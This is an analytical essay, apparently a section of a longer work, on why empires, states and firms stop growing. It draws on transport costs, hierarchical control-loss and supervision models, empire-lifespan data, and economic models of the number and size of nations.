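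Both empires managed with so few senior officials because local elites handled much of the local administration. Rome relied on the councils of its roughly 2,000 cities, which were made up of rich landowners. They collected the taxes and often had to cover any shortfall themselves. In return, they kept their local power and could hope for a career in imperial service.

In China, people who had passed the state examinations, or bought a degree, formed a privileged class called the gentry. With their families, they made up about 1.3% of the population. They managed local projects such as bridges and dikes, and some paid peasants' taxes for them and charged for the service. The gentry could complain to a magistrate's superiors, so magistrates rarely overcharged them.

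This arrangement makes a large domain cheap to run, but it limits what the ruler can do. The gentry could protect themselves from a corrupt magistrate, while the peasants bore the burden of his corruption. A ruler who wanted to tax the local elite more heavily would have needed its help to collect the money.

### What it cost to cross the Roman Empire

ORBIS, a model that Walter Scheidel and Elijah Meeks created at Stanford University, estimates travel times and transport prices across the Roman world in about AD 200. It joins the main roads, rivers and sea routes into one network and allows for the season. For travel by road, it uses typical daily distances. Rome to London is roughly 2,000 km by road, so the journey would take about this long without the sea crossing:

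| Way of travelling | Distance per day | Time for 2,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Relay of horses | 250 km | 8 days |
| Single rider | 56 km | 36 days |
| Army on the march | 30 km | 67 days |
| Ox cart | 12 km | 167 days |

An emperor could hear about a revolt long before he could send an army to stop it. This is one reason Rome kept most of its soldiers near the frontiers, but their commanders could also use them against the emperor.

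Moving goods by land was extremely expensive. In ORBIS, carrying grain by road costs about 50 times as much per kilometre as carrying it by sea. The Mediterranean is about 3,700 km long, so shipping grain from one end to the other would cost about as much as carting it 75 km inland. The prices come from an edict of AD 301 that set legal maximums. Real prices may have been quite different, but the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion.

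The Roman Empire could ship grain to its capital from Egypt, 2,000 km away, but couldn't afford to cart it there from most of inland Gaul. Distance on a map is therefore a poor measure of what it cost to use a province's resources. An empire around a sea could be much larger than one that depended on carts, and an inland province's taxes were better spent on troops nearby.

### Longer borders and larger areas

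Large states have one clear geometric advantage. If a round country doubles its radius, its area becomes four times as large but its border only twice as long, so there is twice as much land to tax for the defence of each kilometre of border.

But the border is now twice as far from the capital. If the cost of defending each kilometre rises in proportion to that distance, the total cost quadruples, as does the area. If the population is evenly spread, the share of resources spent on defence stays constant, so *b* = 1 in the test from the first section. If the cost per kilometre rises with the square of the distance, the total cost rises eightfold and *b* = 1.5, the value at which controlling the whole world cost more than the world produced.

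A domain that covered the whole Earth would have no border to defend, but it would still have to police places far from its capital.

Kuperman (2018), in *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division*, put these forces into a computer simulation. It begins with 400 small states on a square grid, each with nine cells and a capital in the middle. Neighbours fight, and the winner takes territory from the loser. In one version, a state's power is:

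power = area ÷ exp(*γ* × *M*)

The simulation calculates *M* by adding up the squared distances from the capital to each border cell, giving coasts less weight because they are easier to defend. The constant *γ* sets how quickly a long or distant border reduces power. The stronger state usually wins a fight.

When Kuperman decided every fight at random, one state eventually conquered the whole grid. When power decided the fights instead, states grew until their borders became too long and too far away, and several states survived. They kept fighting, but the map no longer changed much. In a version that also accounted for the distance to the border under attack, the surviving capitals tended to be nearer the middle of their countries.

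In the version above, the radius at which a state is strongest depends only weakly on *γ*. Cutting *γ* to an eighth of its value doubles that radius and leaves a quarter as many states. Going from 100 states to one would require cutting *γ* to about a thousandth of its value.

The simulation shows how rival states could limit one another's growth, but not that such a limit must exist. The border term is inside an exponential, so it always outweighs area in the end. Provinces also can't break away, so a state that conquered the whole grid would last forever.

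### Did larger empires fall sooner?

The political scientist Rein Taagepera estimated the areas of large states over the past 5,000 years. By his figures, the Assyrian Empire reached 1.4 million square kilometres, the Persian Empire 5.5 million, the Mongol Empire 24 million and the British Empire 35.5 million. If empires have a maximum size, it has risen a great deal.

In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman used Taagepera's data to study 41 empires from before AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifespans followed an exponential distribution, so an old empire was no more likely to collapse in the next year than a young one. Any empire would have about a 37% chance of collapsing within the next century.

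If the cost of control built up over time, older empires should have been more likely to fall. *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), a later study of several hundred premodern states, did find that the risk rose for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. Both studies examine age rather than size, so neither shows whether larger empires fell sooner.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose that a growing burden of administration and coordination eventually makes empires shrink. They call this burden the "chronophage", or time-eater. In their model, an empire's area grows each year at this rate:

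growth rate = *r* × (1 − e^(*αt*))

Here *t* is the number of years since the empire's peak, negative before it. For the British Empire, they estimate that *r* is 1.31% and *α* is 7.05% a year. With these values, its area would grow by 0.7% a year ten years before the peak, shrink by 1.3% a year ten years after it, and shrink by nearly 10% a year thirty years after it.

With different values of *r* and *α*, the same curve roughly matches the rise and fall of all 14 empires in the study. But the burden in the equation depends only on time. An empire that stopped growing early would face the same increase in burden as one that conquered a continent, so a good fit can't show that size causes decline.

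Their direct evidence for the burden is also thin. They note that Britain's Colonial Service grew by 5–7% a year, from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. But it grew fastest after 1947, when the empire was already shrinking. For Nazi Germany, they use the square root of GDP, which reflects how much the economy produced rather than how much was spent on control.

Roman and colleagues also leave out eight empires that don't meet the model's conditions: the Roman, Byzantine, Ottoman, Holy Roman, Ming, Safavid, Dutch and Danish. They exclude Rome because its administration grew along with its territory and it stayed near its maximum size for a long time. Rome is therefore a counterexample to the idea that administrative costs soon bring down every large empire, and excluding it makes the pattern look more general than it is.

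Their fitted curves can still give a rough answer about size. The table compares Taagepera's peak areas with how long each empire stayed above half its peak on the fitted curve. It leaves out the four short-lived wartime empires, including Nazi Germany.

| Empire | Peak area (million km²) | Years above half its peak |
|---|---|---|
| British | 35.5 | 90 |
| Mongol | 24.0 | 110 |
| Qing | 14.7 | 200 |
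| Spanish | 13.7 | 160 |
| French | 11.5 | 60 |
| Caliphate | 11.1 | 170 |
| Portuguese | 5.5 | 170 |
| Mughal | 4.0 | 130 |
| Seljuk | 3.9 | 90 |
| Delhi Sultanate | 3.2 | 140 |

The rank correlation between size and duration is almost exactly zero. Ten empires are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the curves smooth over sudden losses of territory, such as the 90% that Portugal lost between 1820 and 1822. But these figures don't support the claim that larger empires fall sooner.

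### Overstretch, rivals and heirs

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy made the best-known argument that great powers take on more military commitments than their economies can support, which he called "imperial overstretch". High military spending leaves less for investment, so the economy falls further behind its rivals and the commitments become harder to afford. One of his examples was Habsburg Spain, which fought on several fronts for decades. Under Philip II it defaulted on its debts four times, despite the silver it received from the Americas.

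Overstretch depends on commitments and relative wealth more than on area. A state can become overstretched without gaining any territory if its rivals grow faster. Kennedy warned that the United States was at risk, but the Soviet Union broke up first. Kuperman notes that the sociologist Randall Collins had predicted the Soviet breakup from a theory in which overextension plays a large part. This supports the theory, but one successful prediction can't show how often overextension causes states to break up.

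Many empires ended because of rivals or disputed successions. The Persian Empire lasted about two centuries until Alexander the Great, who started with a much smaller kingdom, conquered it. His empire was about the same size and covered most of the same land, but he died in 323 BC without an adult heir, and his generals soon divided it. Size and distance had hardly changed, so they can't explain why one lasted two centuries and the other broke up within a few years.

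Size can make a disputed succession more likely, though. Rome needed large armies on distant frontiers, and their commanders could use them to claim the throne. More than 20 emperors ruled between 235 and 284, and most died violently. For part of that time, separate rulers held Gaul and much of the Roman east.

In 293 the emperor Diocletian tried to solve the problem by dividing the work among four rulers, each closer to a threatened frontier. This made it easier to respond to invasions and revolts. But after Diocletian retired in 305, the new rulers and their rivals fought one another for most of the next two decades. A power that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, but it could still break up in this way if it relied on commanders with their own armies and ambitions.

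## How control is lost through layers of an organization

Even officials with no ambitions can weaken a ruler's control, because orders and reports change as they pass from one person to the next. The narrower the span of control (the number of subordinates each official supervises), the more people orders and reports have to pass through.

### How many people one person can supervise

The British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that the average brain can manage three to six others. He advised groups of about three near the top of an organization and about six near the bottom. In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to explain such limits by counting relationships, in a paper later reprinted as *Relationship in Organization* (Graicunas, 1937).

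Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. Each behaves differently when the other is present, which adds two more. Dick's opinion of Harry and Harry's opinion of Dick bring the total to six. With *n* subordinates, the total is:

relationships = *n* × (2^(*n* − 1) + *n* − 1)

Graicunas counted 44 relationships for a supervisor with four subordinates, 100 with five and 24,708 with twelve. He concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and preferably four, unless their work is routine.

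The count overstates the problem because it includes every relationship that could exist, however little it matters. Nobody who supervises twelve people keeps track of all 4,083 groups they could form. The argument for the recommended limit is circular. Graicunas assumed that a supervisor could watch 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 involving groups, which are exactly the totals for four subordinates.

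Graicunas himself allowed larger spans where subordinates' work doesn't overlap. A British divisional general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Most people deal with only a few of those around them. Phone records cited by Yang and colleagues suggest that the total number of contacts in a population grows as the population to the power 1.2. At that rate, each person in a city 1,000 times as large would have about four times as many contacts.

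Even if Graicunas's count were right, it wouldn't mean that a large organization is harder to supervise than a small one. A larger organization needs more layers, but if nobody has more than five subordinates, no supervisor has more than 100 relationships to watch, whether the organization has 50 people or 8 billion.

### Williamson's model

The economist Oliver Williamson worked out how an organization's layers affect control in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967). *Control loss* is the share of leaders' intentions that is lost as orders and reports pass through a hierarchy.

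Suppose each supervisor has *s* subordinates, and a fraction *c* of the top's intentions survives each link between one level and the next. With *L* links, the bottom layer has *s*^*L* people. To reach *N* people, a hierarchy therefore needs this many links:

*L* = log *N* ÷ log *s*

The losses multiply, so the share that reaches the bottom is:

surviving share = *c*^*L*

As in the first section, a span of ten means seven links for 10 million people and about ten for 8 billion.

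| Share surviving each link (*c*) | Share reaching 10 million people | Share reaching 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 93% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 99.3% | 99% |

At *c* = 0.9, 48% of each intention would survive under a ruler of 10 million people. Making the population 800 times larger, to cover the whole world, would reduce that share only to 35%.

The decline is slow because the number of links grows with the logarithm of the population. Combining the two formulas gives a power law:

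surviving share = *N*^(log *c* ÷ log *s*)

With *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, the exponent is −0.046. The useful work the ruler gets from *N* people then grows as *N* to the power 0.954, so the number of people needed grows as the amount of work to the power 1.05. This is far below the 1.45 or so at which control would use up a whole world's resources in the first section's example, although the exponent *b* there measured spending on control, which isn't quite the same thing.

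Smaller spans might improve supervision, but they also add links. With five subordinates per supervisor instead of ten, 8 billion people need about 14 links, so the smaller span improves overall control only if it raises *c* from 0.9 to more than about 0.93. Smaller spans also increase the wage bill because they require more managers. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs managers' wages against delays in decisions and finds that spans should widen towards the bottom, as Hamilton advised.

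### Why the model needs wages to limit size

Control loss alone doesn't give the hierarchy a best size. Each added layer multiplies the workforce by *s* and the surviving share by *c*, so useful work keeps growing as long as *c* × *s* is more than 1. With ten subordinates per supervisor, a new layer would reduce useful work only if it lost more than nine tenths of the intentions passed down to it.

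Williamson got a limit by adding wages. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of economic theories of organization, gives a simple version of the model. Suppose the work of a perfectly directed worker is worth *P*, workers earn *w*, and pay at each level is *β* times the pay at the level below. Profit is then approximately:

profit = *P* × (*c* × *s*)^*L* − *w* × *s*^*L* × *s* ÷ (*s* − *β*)

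Output per worker falls with every layer but the wage bill per worker doesn't, so at some point a new layer costs more than it brings in. The most profitable number of links is:

*L* = log[(*w* ÷ *P*) × *s* ÷ (*s* − *β*) × log *s* ÷ log(*cs*)] ÷ log *c*

The table shows this for spans of control of ten, with people at each level earning 1.5 times as much as those one level below. The number of links can be fractional.

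| *c* | Value of a perfectly directed worker's output | Best number of links | Workers at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 × the wage | 4.6 | 39,000 |
| 0.9 | 3 × the wage | 8.4 | 275 million |
| 0.95 | 2 × the wage | 9.9 | 8 billion |
| 0.99 | 2 × the wage | 52 | about 10^52 |

The model gives a limit whenever *c* is below 1, but that limit can be anywhere from the size of an ordinary company to far more people than have ever lived. Williamson assumed a value for *c* instead of deriving or measuring it, so we can't use the model to work out which row of the table is realistic.

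Other models also need an extra cost to produce a limit. Stauffer's *Optimization of hierarchical structures of information flow* uses a computer simulation in which each link loses a fixed fraction of the information. The best size was finite, at about five layers, once the simulation included a cost for building the network. In the model in *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), layers damp instability but also weaken signals and delay corrections. Resistance to control becomes a hard barrier at a certain depth.

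A ruler may keep expanding where a firm would stop. A firm has to pay all its workers, while a ruler pays only officials, because the subjects mostly support themselves. If each official supervises ten people, there is about one official for every nine people at the bottom, however large the domain is. A ruler who gets 35% obedience from 8 billion people also directs far more effort than one who gets 48% from 10 million. But the ruler could still be in danger if subjects use some of the other 65% of their effort to organize a revolt.

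### Honest mistakes and slanted reports

Williamson took the idea of control loss partly from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. A drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after 18 people copied it, each from the previous person's version. Participants often believed they had passed on everything important.

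*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that later experiments confirm that longer chains produce more errors. But unlike Bartlett's participants, an organization can, for example, put an order in writing and ask the recipient to repeat it back. If these checks catch nine errors out of ten, *c* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the share surviving ten links rises from 35% to 90%.

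Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that such remedies only postpone failure. In their simulation, a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions and so gets less useful answers. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs, each covering 100 rounds of decisions. The collapses depended on the assumption that poor questions get disproportionately poor answers. In an earlier version, where answers worsened only in proportion to the questions, control varied but never collapsed. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable.

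Honest mistakes partly cancel out when headquarters combines many reports, but deliberate slanting doesn't. Gordon Tullock, an economist who had worked in the US foreign service, stressed this in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). Officials who depend on their superiors for promotion have a reason to report what those superiors want to hear. The superiors then pass the flattering version to their own bosses.

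China's 1958 grain harvest is an extreme example. Officials under pressure to report record crops exaggerated their figures, and the government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes. It later revised this to about 200 million. If six levels of administration had each added just 11%, that would account for the gap. The state took grain from the countryside based on the inflated reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

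The economist Anthony Downs stated a "Law of Diminishing Control", which holds that the larger an organization becomes, the less control those at the top have over its actions. Boulding made a similar point in 1966. He thought the leaders of large, authoritarian organizations were especially likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds."

Downs also discussed remedies in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Leaders can check reports against outside sources, give two offices overlapping duties, skip the middle layers and talk to people at the bottom, or set up a separate body of inspectors. But Downs warned that an attempt to control one large organization tends to create another, and the inspectors also need supervision.

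### Supervising the supervisors

Supervisors need supervision too. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, found that whether the cost of supervision gets out of hand as an organization grows depends on whether workers know when someone will check on them.

In their model, workers lose pay only if a supervisor catches them idling, so they work harder when a check is more likely. An owner who supervises everyone alone can't expand far, because each new worker lowers the chance that any of the others will be checked. But the owner can hire supervisors and check on them in the same way.

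For example, suppose an owner supervises ten workers, who each work 90% of the time. Each produces $900 a week and earns $600 on average. A supervisor who also works 90% of the time can watch nine people as closely as the owner watched ten. Promoting one worker to supervise nine new ones changes the weekly accounts like this:

| Change | Weekly effect |
|---|---|
| Output of nine new workers | +$8,100 |
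| Lost output of the promoted worker | −$900 |
| Wages of nine new workers | −$5,400 |
| Net gain | +$1,800 |

The owner can repeat this at every new layer, and each promotion brings the same gain. So the firm can grow without limit, even though everyone idles 10% of the time and every supervisor needs supervising.

The result changes if workers know exactly when someone is watching, because they then work only during those times. Keeping ten people working for 90% of the week takes nine weeks of supervisors' time. Those supervisors need just as much watching, so the owner's time eventually limits all of the firm's work. Checking unpredictably takes much less of supervisors' time, because people who might be caught at any moment also work when nobody is watching.

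Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that Camacho and White refuted the result mathematically in 1981. But Mookherjee presents it as valid and describes two later variations in which firms can still grow without limit under plausible conditions.

In Calvo and Wellisz's model, managers affect output only by getting others to work. In 1994 the economist Yingyi Qian obtained a limit on firm size by instead multiplying output by the effort of every manager in the chain. If they all work at 90%, ten layers of managers reduce output to 35% of what it would be at full effort, as in Williamson's model. Mookherjee objects that Qian doesn't explain why a manager's effort should matter beyond its effect on subordinates. One possible reason is that managers also turn general orders into specific ones, and a mistake there spoils the work of everyone below them, however hard they work.

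The Qing emperors had difficulty auditing a large country. Calvo and Wellisz's result suggests that a ruler could hire more auditors, and others to audit them, but collusion makes this harder. In a 1986 model by Jean Tirole, which Mookherjee explains, a worker can bribe a supervisor to hide evidence. The owner then has to reward supervisors for reporting such evidence and give workers less to gain from hiding it, which also weakens workers' incentive to work hard. In some models collusion limits the size of a firm, but in another the firm can keep growing because supervisors with overlapping duties check one another's reports.

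### Adding up reports takes time

Honest and accurate reports still take time to process. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled managers as processors with limited capacity. He measured an organization's efficiency by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to reach a decision.

Suppose headquarters needs the total of *N* reported numbers, and a clerk can add two numbers in a day. One clerk working alone would need almost *N* days. With enough clerks, the organization can add all the remaining numbers in pairs each day, halving how many are left, so the total takes about log₂ *N* days.

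Adding up 10 million reports takes 24 days. Adding up 8 billion takes 33 days, but requires 4 billion clerks on the first day. With 80 million clerks, each would first spend 99 days adding up a batch of 100 reports, and combining the batch totals would take another 27 days.

Hiring more people shortens the wait up to a point, but the minimum wait rises with the size of the problem. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, called this the "iron law of delay". The minimum rises slowly, though, and faster processors reduce it at every size. If each addition took a second instead of a day, 33 rounds would take 33 seconds.

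*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) showed that whether the delay in processing information limits a firm's size depends on the decision. In one case, a firm has to match its output to the total demand of sales offices whose markets change independently. As the firm grows, most of the figures behind its decision become out of date. Eventually it does hardly any better than it would with no information, so several smaller firms would do better.

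When all the offices follow a common trend, apart from random differences, a large firm can study a few of them, as a small firm would, and apply the result everywhere. Its decisions are as timely as the small firm's, and it spreads the cost of the study over more offices. A world government could likewise set a single interest rate based on a sample of the economy, but it would have much more trouble deciding every day how much each town should produce.

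*Assessing performance tradeoffs in hierarchical organizations using a diffusive coupling model* (2026) finds that some organizations face a trade-off between how fast information spreads up the hierarchy and how fast the whole organization can coordinate.

### Sending only the hard problems up

Most daily business never needs to reach the top of an organization, although Williamson assumed that intentions must pass through every layer. The economist Luis Garicano set out a theory of problem-solving hierarchies in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), and Bloom and colleagues later used it to study computers in firms.

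Suppose each worker faces ten problems a day, solves nine and passes one to a manager. A manager with ten subordinates also receives ten problems a day, solves nine and passes one up. The same is true at every level, so the person at the top gets ten problems a day, however many layers there are.

This greatly reduces the average control loss. Nine problems in ten never leave the worker, and only one in a hundred travels more than one link. If *c* is 0.9 and the answer loses as much on the way down as the question did on the way up, about 98% of the information survives on average. But the problems that go to the top may require the most important decisions, and if the top is ten links up, the question and answer together pass through 20 links and only 12% of the information survives.

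Some evidence suggests that this way of dividing work is worth the extra layers. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) estimated that it raises the output of American law offices by at least 30%, compared with offices whose lawyers don't specialize this way. These gains depend on people wanting help with their hard problems. Lawyers who are stuck usually want it, unlike disloyal governors.

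### Do larger organizations need more administrators?

The sociologist Peter Blau found that larger organizations employed a smaller share of administrators, even though they had more layers. His paper *A Formal Theory of Differentiation in Organizations* (1970) drew on a study of the American state agencies that ran employment offices and unemployment insurance. Larger agencies had more levels, departments and kinds of job, which required more administration. But each supervisor also oversaw more people, which reduced the need for administrators by more than the added complexity increased it. The share of administrative staff therefore fell with size, though more and more slowly. This is some evidence that extra layers don't make control much more expensive.

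Blau's method made some of this decline likely from the start. The administrative share is administrators divided by total staff, so any error that makes an agency look larger also makes its administrative share look smaller. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by relating the number of managers directly to size. They studied American universities as well as the companies and federal agencies in the first section, and the exponents for universities ranged from 0.79 to 0.85. At 0.85, a university ten times as large has about seven times as many managers. Even Wikipedia, which has no conventional chain of command, had an exponent of 0.78 for its administrators.

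This is good evidence that growth doesn't require an ever larger share of managers, but it doesn't contradict Williamson. In his model, if every manager supervises ten people, there is one manager for about every nine workers at any size. Extra layers do harm because more of what the people at the top intend gets lost, and a count of managers doesn't measure that loss.

A count of managers leaves out the time that other employees spend on forms, meetings and reports. In the United States, managers receive about 15% of total pay. Radner estimated that more than a third of employees in American firms, and perhaps half, process information or support those who do. Yang and colleagues suggest that the burden of complying with procedures could explain why large organizations feel more bureaucratic even though they have fewer managers per head.

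### Why very large firms exist

*Diseconomies of Scale* points out that if size had no costs, we would expect one firm to end up producing everything, which hasn't happened. Canback adds in *Limits of Firm Size* that if each industry had a best firm size, firms should stop growing when they reach it, and growing demand should lead to more firms instead of larger ones, which hasn't happened either.

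In a doctoral thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002), Staffan Canbäck looked for *diseconomies of scale*, meaning costs per unit that rise as an organization grows, in data on the 784 largest American manufacturers in 1998. Canbäck, Samouel and Price published an article based on the thesis in 2006. They found that bureaucratic problems held back large firms, but that economies of scale offset some of the harm. Splitting a company into largely self-contained divisions also helped. This is moderate evidence for Williamson's view. The data cover a single year and include only firms that had already become large, so those that size had hurt most may be missing.

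Canbäck wrote that no American company at the time of the research had more than a million employees or more than ten levels. But Walmart now has about two million employees and Amazon about one and a half million. In *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (2001), the economist Robert Axtell found no sign of a best size. The number of American firms above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, from the smallest firms to the largest.

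The existence of such firms shows that control loss doesn't set a low limit on size, but not that the loss is zero. If a firm with spans of ten grows from 10,000 workers to two million, it needs 2.3 more links, so at *c* = 0.9 the surviving share falls by about 22%. The larger firm still produces more value per worker if cheaper purchasing, a better-known brand or shared research makes each unit of well-directed work more than about 27% more valuable.

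Large firms can also choose work that is easy to supervise. A retail chain's headquarters can compare sales across thousands of similar shops without following what each employee does. Firms can hire contractors or sell a division that has become too hard to manage. A ruler who wants to keep a whole domain has fewer options, since a province that is hard to control may also be the most likely to rebel if left alone.

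## Governing more people with different wants

Even if every order arrived intact and every official obeyed, people in different provinces might still want different laws, languages and religions from their government. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) treats these differences as the main disadvantage of a large state. A larger state has more taxpayers to share the cost of an army or a court system, but it also has more people who want policies very different from the ones it adopts.

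Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg argue in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (2004) that administrative costs limit only very large countries. The median country at the time had fewer than six million people, so they thought something else must keep most countries small.

### The cheapest number of states

Suppose the world's people live evenly spaced along a line of length one. A person's position represents both where they live and what they want. The line contains *N* states of equal length, each with its government in the middle, and each government costs *k* however many people it serves. A government that suits someone perfectly is worth *g* to that person. Each unit of distance from the government reduces this value by a fraction *a* of *g*, or *ga*.

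Each state is 1/*N* long, so its farthest residents are 1/(2*N*) from the government and the average distance is 1/(4*N*). The total cost for the whole world is:

total cost = *Nk* + *ga* ÷ (4*N*)

Each additional state costs another *k* and reduces the mismatch by less than the one before. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal:

*N* = √(*ga* ÷ 4*k*)

A single state costs *k* + *ga*/4, and two states cost 2*k* + *ga*/8. A single state is therefore cheapest when *k* is more than *ga*/8.

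For example, suppose each government costs 1% of the world's income, and a person at the opposite end of the line from the government would suffer a mismatch as bad as losing all their income (*ga* = 100%).

| States | Cost of governments | Cost of mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% | 26% |
| 2 | 2% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

Five states are cheapest, but a single world state would be cheapest if each government cost more than 12.5% of the world's income or if *ga* fell below 8%.

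When a state grows by taking in more of the line, its population rises and so does people's average distance from the government. Its total mismatch cost therefore grows with the square of its population. That would be an exponent of 2 in the share-of-resources test, but the test concerns what the ruler spends, and here the subjects bear the cost. If the population grew but the range of wants did not, the exponent would be 1.

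The line is a drastic simplification, because people in one city may disagree with each other more than with people a thousand kilometres away. Mismatch can also be worse than the model allows. An Independent Institute review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book on the subject points out that a policy can have negative value for some people, as when the state enforces religious conformity.

### Why voters split states and dictators enlarge them

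Majority voting can break up a state that is worth keeping. Suppose a government costs 20% of the world's income instead of 1%. One state then costs 45% in total and two cost 52.5%, so a single state is better overall.

Suppose everyone pays the same tax and votes on whether to split the state in half. A split would raise the tax from 20% of income to 40%. Everyone who lives more than a quarter of the line from the middle would be a quarter of the line closer to a government. That is worth 25% of income to them, so they would gain 5% after the tax increase. Some people slightly nearer the middle would also gain, and in total 55% of voters would support the split. A person in the middle would lose 45%, and the average loss across all voters would be 7.5% of income, but the majority has no reason to take this into account.

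In general, a majority would split a single world state if *k* is less than *ga*/4, but splitting it reduces total cost only if *k* is less than *ga*/8.

People near the middle could pay those at the edges to stay. Spolaore (2012) explains in *The Economics of Political Borders* why such payments are rare. It is hard to measure how much someone dislikes a government, and the central government can stop paying once the region has given up its chance to leave. An outside guarantee may help. After separatist violence in the German-speaking Italian province of Bolzano, Italy signed a treaty with Austria in 1971 that promised the province more autonomy and provided for disputes to go to the International Court of Justice.

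The Independent Institute's reviewer objects that the result depends on losses from mismatch rising in a straight line. If a small minority at the edges suffered extreme losses, the majority might outvote it and keep a state that ought to split. So the argument gives good reason to expect voters to choose the wrong number of states, but weaker reason to expect too many.

Dictators have a different incentive. Suppose a ruler taxes everyone equally, pays for the government and keeps the rest. To stay in power, the ruler has to keep a fraction *δ* of the subjects above some minimum level of welfare. The easiest people to satisfy are those closest to the government, so the ruler can ignore everyone farther away. Alesina and colleagues assume that competing rulers end up with the borders that give them the largest total surplus, in which case the number of states is:

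*N* = √(*δga* ÷ 2*k*)

With *k* at 1% and *ga* at 100%, as in the first example, this gives:

| Share of subjects each ruler must satisfy | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 18% | 3 |
| 8% | 2 |
| 2% | 1 |

Rulers who need the support of less than half the population therefore build states that are too large for their subjects' good. But the Independent Institute's reviewer notes that a dictator may have to keep everyone content enough not to revolt. In that case *δ* is 100%, and the dictator builds a state that is too small.

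A ruler with no rivals might expand further. Suppose subjects revolt if their income after tax, minus their loss from mismatch, is less than 40% of their income before tax. A ruler who had to satisfy everyone with one tax rate would get the largest surplus from 60% of the line, because expanding further would mean cutting the tax for everybody. A ruler who could tax distant subjects less would profit from ruling the whole line, because people at the ends would lose the equivalent of 50% of their income to mismatch and could still pay 10% in tax.

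### When unmet wants cost the ruler anything

Discontent hurts a ruler who governs by force only when people resist, evade taxes or work less. In *A General Theory of Power Concentration*, Gerring, Jaeger and Maguire (2016) argue that even the most authoritarian ruler has to reckon with people who ignore laws, avoid taxes, refuse military service or try to secede. In Sng's model of Qing China, fear of revolt also limits how much the emperor can collect.

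In the first example, suppose that only a twentieth of the mismatch turns into losses for the ruler. The ruler's own *ga* is then 5% instead of 100%. Since *k* is 1%, which is more than an eighth of 5%, a single world state would be cheapest for the ruler. Its subjects would still suffer a mismatch worth 25% of their income.

Rulers can also try to change what people want. Alesina and Reich (2013), in *Nation Building*, list methods that include schooling, a common language, roads, bans on local cultures and even genocide. Spolaore notes that the autocratic Ottoman government could tolerate very different minorities, while governments that became more democratic in the last two centuries often tried to make their populations more alike. A government that depends on popular support has more to gain from reducing disagreement.

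Some dissatisfied regions fight to leave. In Spolaore's model, three regions of equal population share a government that follows the wishes of the middle region. Let *f* be what a separate government would cost per person, and *h* the mismatch cost for each person in the two outer regions. Sharing one government saves everyone two thirds of *f*, so the outer regions want to leave if *h* is greater than that. Both sides buy weapons, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. If both sides spend what is best for them, the result is:

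chance of breakup = (*h*/*f* − 2/3) ÷ (*h*/*f* − 1/3)

| *h*/*f* | Chance of breakup | Is the union worth keeping overall? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 (no revolt) | yes |
| 0.8 | 29% | yes |
| 1 | 50% | no difference |
| 2 | 80% | no |

The middle region fights only to keep its share of the savings. A ruler who also took taxes from the outer regions would have more to lose and would presumably spend more on weapons. The model also assumes that both sides pay the same price for military strength, so a ruler with much better weapons would face a lower risk.

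In this model, foreign enemies help hold a state together because they make a separate defence more expensive and so raise *f*. Spolaore quotes President Reagan, who told the United Nations in 1987 that an alien threat would quickly make humanity forget its differences. A world state would normally have no outside enemy, so it would save its people less money on defence and give them less reason to stay.

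### How trade changes the best size

Large states also have large home markets, which matter most when borders obstruct trade. Suppose trade barriers would make a tiny country 21% poorer than it would be if the whole world were one market, and that the loss shrinks in proportion as the country grows. In the first example, this would reduce the best number of states from five to two. With free trade, small countries can sell to everyone, so the best number returns to five.

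Alesina and colleagues therefore expect freer trade to break up large countries. This fits the period since the Second World War, when the number of independent countries rose from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002. But Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, report that the number fell from 125 to 54 between 1830 and 1914, during the previous great expansion of trade. Freer trade may make small countries more viable, but larger ones may still take them over.

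In *A Linear Model of Geopolitics*, Li and Zhang (2026) model trade and borders together. In their model, places along a line differ in how close they are to everyone else. Trade inside a state is free, and the cost of foreign goods rises with their distance from the border. Landowners draw the borders. A larger state gives them cheaper goods, but they bear the cost of governing it, which rises in proportion to its size. Each state expands until the gain from moving its border outwards is no greater than the extra cost of governing.

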